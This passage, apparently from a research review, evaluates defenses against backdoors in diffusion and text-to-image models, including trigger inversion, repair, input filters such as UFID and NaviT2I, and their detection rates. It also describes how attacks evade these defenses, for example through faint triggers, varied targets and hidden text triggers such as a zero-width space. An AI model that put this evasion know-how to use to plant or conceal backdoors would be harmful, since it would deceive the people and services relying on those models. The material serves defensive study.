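For triggers with lengths in the tens, the score changes from strongly positive to strongly negative over a small range of distances, so for any one model the filter should catch either nearly all triggered inputs or nearly none. Mo and colleagues' result for TERD's estimation stage alone may be an example. The filter caught 94.44% of triggered inputs, which equals 17/18. If they averaged over three attacks with six set-ups each, as in their main experiment, the filter may have caught all triggered inputs in 17 set-ups and none in the other. They don't give separate figures that would confirm this.

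A pattern that reliably produces the target can still be useless as a filter. In Truong and Le's 2024 experiments, PureDiffusion's pattern for the 14-pixel stop sign produced the hat in 87.5% of attempts but was 38.77 away from the true trigger. If the trigger is zero outside the sign, its length is at most 24.2 and the score is −7.3 or lower, so practically every triggered input would pass the filter. If the area around the sign is black, coded as −1, the trigger could have a length of 55 and the score would be at least 8.3. Neither the distance nor the success rate shows which case applies, and Truong and Le didn't test a filter.

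The loss they added in 2025 reduced the distance for this combination to 15.63, while attack success rose only to 91.32%. With a trigger length of 24.2, the score would now be at least 4.3. The filter would then catch almost everything it had previously missed, even though r̂ produces the hat about as often as before.

The service gets no warning when the filter fails. The false alarm rate depends only on the length of r̂, so a long but wrong pattern causes almost no false alarms, and the service would see no rejected inputs. False alarms are noticeable only when r̂ is short, at about 2.3% for a length of 4.

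Some of these failures occur because the threshold is set as if r̂ were exact. Suppose r̂ contains the whole white patch plus an unrelated pattern of length 30. The score is −4, and the filter catches about 3 triggered inputs in 100,000. Yet the average triggered input is 15 standard deviations above the average ordinary one. A threshold 5 standard deviations above the ordinary average would catch practically all triggered inputs and reject fewer than one ordinary input in a million. This change wouldn't help in the example with lengths of 5 and 4, where the two averages are only 0.6 standard deviations apart.

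### Searching again after a repair

The evidence partly supports An and colleagues on removal. Their repair, which used 20 updates and no clean images, relied on an inverted trigger but also disabled the attacker's own. However, a second search found another pattern that still produced the hat.

A defender who tested only the first r̂, or even only the true trigger, would have missed this. A backdoor is gone only if no pattern produces the target, and testing one pattern can't establish that. Testing the r̂ used in the repair is especially weak evidence, because the repair trained the network to respond differently to that pattern.

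Elijah's complete repair also trains on clean images. An and colleagues tested the repaired model with the attacker's trigger and don't report searching it again for other triggers. Attack success fell to zero, which shows that the original trigger stopped working but not that every substitute did. Finding a substitute that still works would require a new search on the fully repaired model.

A company can run that search itself. If it finds a pattern that produces the old target, the repair has failed, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because a search can also miss an intact backdoor. On DDPM models with the large stop sign, Elijah's inverted trigger never produced the hat even before any repair, so an unsuccessful search afterwards would mean little. If a method finds a working pattern in half of all backdoored models, one unsuccessful search only halves the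 odds that a backdoor remains. More searches from new starting points help, but each one lowers the odds by less than half if they all fail for the same reason.

An inaccurate trigger is sometimes enough to repair a model. Jiang and colleagues' pruning worked even with inverted triggers that rarely produced similar images. Work on image classifiers suggests that whether an inaccurate trigger is enough depends on the attack. In *DISTIL* (2025), Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues repaired backdoored classifiers by training them on correctly labeled clean pictures with recovered triggers added. They compared triggers from seven inversion methods, including Neural Cleanse and their own, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

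| Attack | Attack success before repair | After repair with Neural Cleanse's triggers | After repair with DISTIL's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed, visible trigger) | 94.4% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| BppAttack (trigger varies between pictures) | 99.8% | 97.6% | 9.0% |

The repair worked about equally well against BadNets with triggers from either method, but with Neural Cleanse's triggers it left the BppAttack backdoor almost intact. A company that had seen the repair work on BadNets would have had no reason to expect it to fail on BppAttack.

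### Patterns that nobody planted

Substitutes also make it harder to judge whether a model has a backdoor. If r̂ doesn't have to look like a plausible trigger, the defender has to judge it by its effect, but clean networks also respond strongly to some patterns. In image classifiers, these patterns are called adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture, often too small to notice, calculated to make a network give the wrong label.

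Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a search over individual pixel values can easily end at an adversarial perturbation instead of a trigger. Clean and backdoored classifiers are both vulnerable to these perturbations, so finding one doesn't show that a classifier is backdoored. The problem gets worse if the attacker also used adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to them. The recovered pattern may then fool a clean classifier more than the backdoored one, in which case the defender will flag the wrong model.

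DISTIL tries to avoid this by restricting where the search can go. It uses a separate, pre-trained diffusion model to generate the candidate trigger. The defender chooses a source label and a possible target label, starts from noise and runs 50 denoising steps. Each step adds the gradient of

log(f(target)/f(source)),

where f is the probability that the suspect classifier assigns to each label. This steers the generator towards patterns that the classifier associates with the target. The generator tends to produce realistic images, so it is less likely than a pixel search to end at a fragile arrangement of pixel values. DISTIL also adds random noise at every step to disrupt patterns that depend on exact values.

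The defender keeps the result if the classifier gives the target label a high enough probability, for example 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times. The defender then adds the pattern to pictures from the source class that the search hasn't used, and subtracts the average probability of the source label from that of the target label. The classifier's score is the largest difference over all pairs of labels. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a planted trigger to carry over to new pictures better than a pattern that exploits an ordinary weakness.

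DISTIL was tested on TrojAI, a collection of clean and backdoored models released in rounds that mostly get harder. In Round 11, the complete method classified 80.4% of the models correctly. Without the added noise, accuracy fell to 76.9%. A version that searched pixel values directly reached only 57.4%, even with clean images. DISTIL with the same kind of images reached 83.9%, so using the generator raised accuracy by 26.5 percentage points. In Round 0, the gain was 10 points.

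These results fit the argument about adversarial perturbations but don't isolate it, because accuracy combines missed backdoors with false alarms. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the pixel search found a convincing pattern in a clean model. Pixel searches also don't always do worse. K-Arm, an older method that searches pixel values, beat DISTIL by 91.3% to 83.1% in Round 0 and was ahead in Rounds 1 and 3, but by Round 11 it had dropped to 61.7%.

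Mirzaei and colleagues tested classifiers and object detectors, using a diffusion model only as a tool. The closest equivalent in a diffusion model is what Jiang and colleagues call a natural trigger, a pattern that makes even a clean model generate similar images. Diff-Cleanse is particularly vulnerable to natural triggers because its search rewards the same similarity that its detector later measures. Elijah's search doesn't reward similar images directly, but it can still find an unusual pattern that has this effect on a clean model.

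DISTIL's test on new pictures would help only partly here. A defender can add r̂ to new draws of noise to check that the effect doesn't depend on the draws used in the search, but a pattern that pushes a clean model towards a plain colour will probably do so for any draw. Trying the same r̂ on other clean models of the same type would be more informative. Elijah and TERD run a separate search on each reference model, which shows what such searches usually return but not whether r̂ works on other models. If r̂ makes several clean models produce similar images, it probably exploits a weakness they share. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor is more likely, though a clean model can also have a weakness of its own.

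## Backdoors that do not have the form the methods assume

Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion, Diff-Cleanse and DIFFDEFEND share four assumptions about the backdoor and the defender, although they rely on them at different stages.

| Assumption | Where the methods rely on it |
|---|---|
| The trigger always leads to the same picture | The detectors of Elijah, DIFFDEFEND and Diff-Cleanse, Diff-Cleanse's search, and PureDiffusion's image test |
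| Triggered noise is clearly different from ordinary noise | TERD's model test and input screening, and PureDiffusion's pattern test |
| The defender has the model's weights | All five searches as published, and every repair |
| The trigger is one fixed pattern in the starting noise | All five searches |

A backdoor that breaks one of these assumptions may still be detectable. If only the detector relies on the assumption, the search may recover a useful pattern that a different detector can be run on.

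### Targets that vary

TrojDiff's target can be a whole class of pictures. When Mo and colleagues tested TrojDiff on celebrity photographs, one target was smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths. Sixteen such pictures show different people against different backgrounds. Elijah's uniformity score compares them pixel by pixel, so it may find them almost as different from each other as any other sixteen faces, and a model with a working backdoor may then score like a clean one.

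Elijah's other measurement, total variation, could still help if the inverted trigger were good enough to produce proper photographs. But Mo and colleagues found that Elijah's inverted triggers sometimes produced very poor images, and in those cases total variation wouldn't separate backdoored models from clean ones either.

TERD's model detector examines the trigger instead of the images, so the target's appearance does not directly affect the result.

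The search that supplies this trigger also works with varied targets, because it mostly uses timesteps at which the target is almost invisible. On the DDPM schedule, the target's weight in the noisy image is about 0.01 at timestep 950 and lower at higher timesteps. Replacing one horse with another hardly changes the network's input at these timesteps, while the trigger is at nearly full strength. TERD's refinement stage does need a target picture, but any horse that the model generates is a valid example of the class. The same reasoning would explain why PureDiffusion's pattern test kept working on models with three targets, while its image test detected only about half.

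### Triggers close to ordinary noise

If a detector measures how far the trigger moves the noise, an attacker can try to evade it with a fainter trigger. Mo and colleagues tested TERD on such triggers by multiplying the whole trigger by a factor η before planting it, for all three attacks. The detection rate, averaged over TERD's trained classifier and its clean-only thresholds, fell only at very low values of η, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff.

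The divergence that TERD measures shrinks quickly as η decreases. For a white 14 × 14 patch in a CIFAR-10 image, reducing the trigger to a tenth of its strength divides the mean divergence by 100, from 0.096 to about 0.001, and the variance by 10,000. The backdoored model will be hard to pick out unless the clean models all give patterns extremely close to zero.

But the faint trigger also damages the model's ordinary images, and Mo and colleagues argue that a defender would notice this just by looking at them. At full strength, the patch has a length of 24, so triggered and ordinary noise are practically never confused. At a tenth of that strength, its length is 2.4, and even the best possible test would mistake about one in nine ordinary draws for a triggered one. The network has to make the same distinction to produce the target only when the trigger is present, so some of its ordinary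 images will go wrong.

This explanation is incomplete for TrojDiff, whose triggers also narrow the noise to 60% of its normal spread in Mo and colleagues' experiments. With a whole-image trigger, the narrower spread alone would make triggered noise easy to distinguish from normal noise, however faint the pattern is. The two would overlap only if the blending factor γ had moved towards 1 as the trigger shrank, and Mo and colleagues don't say whether it did.

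Scaling a trigger down is also the simplest thing an attacker could try. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, later attack papers describe triggers that detectors of this kind miss.

### A defender without the weights

A company that buys image generation from an online service can send inputs and look at the pictures that come back. It can't compute a gradient through the network, so it can't run these searches. In 2025, Guan, Hu and colleagues, in *UFID*, proposed a detector for this situation. It judges one input at a time:

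1. Copy the suspect starting noise several times and add different, faint Gaussian noise to each copy, for example at 1% strength.
2. Have the model generate an image from the original and from every copy.
3. Turn the images into embeddings, as Diff-Cleanse does, and average the similarity over all pairs.
4. Reject the input if the average is above a threshold.

If the input contains a trigger, every copy does too, because the added noise is too faint to hide it, so the images generated from the copies should all show the target. When the input is ordinary noise, Guan and colleagues expect even a small change to produce quite different images.

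That expectation probably depends on the sampler. The DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so it would give different pictures even from identical copies. Because a deterministic sampler adds no noise, starting points that differ by 1% could lead to nearly the same picture, so a defender might need stronger noise to avoid rejecting ordinary inputs.

Guan and colleagues tested UFID on DDPM models with TrojDiff and BadDiffusion backdoors. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average AUROC was 100% after rounding on CIFAR-10 and 99% on celebrity faces.

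UFID also handled TrojDiff's varied targets fairly well. When the target was a class from the training data, the AUROC was 98% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on faces. Like Elijah, UFID looks for images that are alike, but it compares their embeddings. Two different horses have similar embeddings even when their pixels don't match. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID no longer works well when the target images are as varied as the model's ordinary output.

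UFID's results were less impressive with a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, it caught 94% of triggered inputs, and 93% of the inputs it rejected were triggered. If the test contained equal numbers of triggered and ordinary inputs, it rejected about 7% of the ordinary ones. In a service where one request in a thousand carries a trigger, UFID would refuse about 70 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. With an AUROC so close to 100%, a better threshold should have avoided most of these errors, but the defender has to choose it using only a few validation samples. TERD's screening, which needs the model's weights, made no mistakes in the same tests.

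Checking an input takes longer than generating an image. For TrojDiff on CIFAR-10, UFID raised the average time per input from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds. Guan and colleagues found that using four noisy copies balanced speed and accuracy well.

UFID needs a suspect input to test. A company checking whether a model is safe to install has only ordinary noise, which almost never contains a trigger by chance, so UFID could examine a million ordinary noise inputs to a backdoored model and find nothing wrong. It also doesn't return a pattern that the company could use to repair the model.

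Truong and Le's objection that UFID needs a list of candidate triggers therefore applies to checking a model before use, but much less to filtering inputs in a running service, where users' requests replace that list.

### Triggers in text prompts

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion take a prompt as well as starting noise, and an attacker can put the trigger in the prompt. Published examples include the made-up word "mignneko", the phrase "beautiful cat" and a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen. The starting noise is then ordinary, so no pattern r̂ added to it would match the trigger.

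Mo and colleagues left these attacks out of TERD because they considered them easy to stop by cleaning the text encoder, the part of the model that converts the prompt into numbers, or by having people inspect the data. But a person reading a prompt won't see a zero-width space, and cleaning the text encoder won't stop attacks that change only the denoising network. EvilEdit, for example, directly edits some of that network's weights, without any training.

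The defender could try searching the prompt instead of the noise, but gradient descent doesn't work directly on words. It makes small changes to numbers, such as raising a pixel's value from 0.50 to 0.51, and there are no intermediate values between one word and another. The model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and a defender can run gradient descent on those. But the search will usually end at numbers that don't belong to any token, and the nearest real token may not have the same effect.

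Defenders can't practically try every possible long trigger. Stable Diffusion's original text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which makes about 2.4 billion possible pairs, and some triggers are whole sentences. The defender would also have to recognise an unknown target when testing each candidate. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), Zhai, Li and colleagues say that checking a whole text-to-image model remains difficult because the search space is so large and the models have several connected parts.

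Current detectors therefore mostly examine prompts as they arrive. UFID's text version appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt instead of adding noise, and again checks whether the images stay alike. T2IShield, from 2024, uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image. A trigger can make the maps of different words unusually similar.

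Zhai and colleagues object that both methods assume the trigger dominates the image. A trigger does dominate when it replaces the whole image with the attacker's picture, but a text trigger may change only the style, one object or a small patch. The rest of the image still follows the prompt, so it changes when UFID adds a phrase, and the resulting images no longer look alike.

NaviT2I replaces one token of the prompt at a time with a blank, skipping common words such as "the", and records how much the network's activations change. It then divides this change by the change in the prompt's embedding, because removing an important word should have a large effect in any model. A trigger stands out because it affects the activations far more than its contribution to the prompt's meaning would explain. The final score compares the most influential token with the average of the less influential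 ones.

NaviT2I does this only at the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues had switched prompts partway through generation and found that the image followed the earlier prompt, even when the model used the later one for more steps. For a typical caption with six words to check, the method needs about seven network evaluations, compared with 50 for generating the image. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, it took 1.2 seconds per prompt, while T2IShield took 7.5 and UFID took 33.

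The tests of the three methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 captions for each backdoor, half of them containing the trigger. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with T2IShield represented by the more accurate of its two versions.

| Backdoor | What the trigger changes | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Whole image | 72.9% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
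| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | Whole image | 95.7% | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | Whole image | 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Style | 69.1% | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | Part of the image | 47.6% | 62.1% | 97.0% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | Part of the image | 62.4% | 70.7% | 89.7% |
| Personalization | One object | 64.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
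| EvilEdit | One object | 42.7% | 57.8% | 85.5% |

The results mostly support the objection. UFID and T2IShield did best on triggers that replace the whole image and performed close to chance on some of the others. UFID's 72.9% on the first Rickrolling backdoor is an exception not explained by this argument.

Guan and colleagues had reported better results for UFID, with an AUROC between 81% and 96% on the four types of attack that both groups tested. The two groups' results agree closely on VillanDiffusion but differ by about 18 percentage points on the others. The groups used different captions, and Zhai and colleagues were comparing UFID with their own method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different kind of denoising network, UFID was no better than guessing against one Rickrolling backdoor and barely better against the other, because any change to the prompt changed the images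 too much. NaviT2I reached 99.9% and 82.8% on the same two backdoors.

Zhai and colleagues set NaviT2I's threshold for flagging a prompt at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, it will wrongly flag about 12% of clean prompts. In the tests, NaviT2I classified 89.3% of prompts correctly on average, but only 71.7% for EvilEdit.

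The method could also have trouble with a trigger that isn't in any particular word. Zhai and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that responded to prompts written in the style of the Bible. It worked only 28.5% of the time and activated on 16.3% of harmless prompts, so they didn't consider the attack successful and didn't report a detection score for it.

When NaviT2I flags a prompt, the most influential token gives the defender a good idea of what the trigger is. The defender can then search logs for that token or test it in other prompts. But someone has to submit the trigger first, and unlike UFID, NaviT2I needs the model's weights to measure a token's effect.
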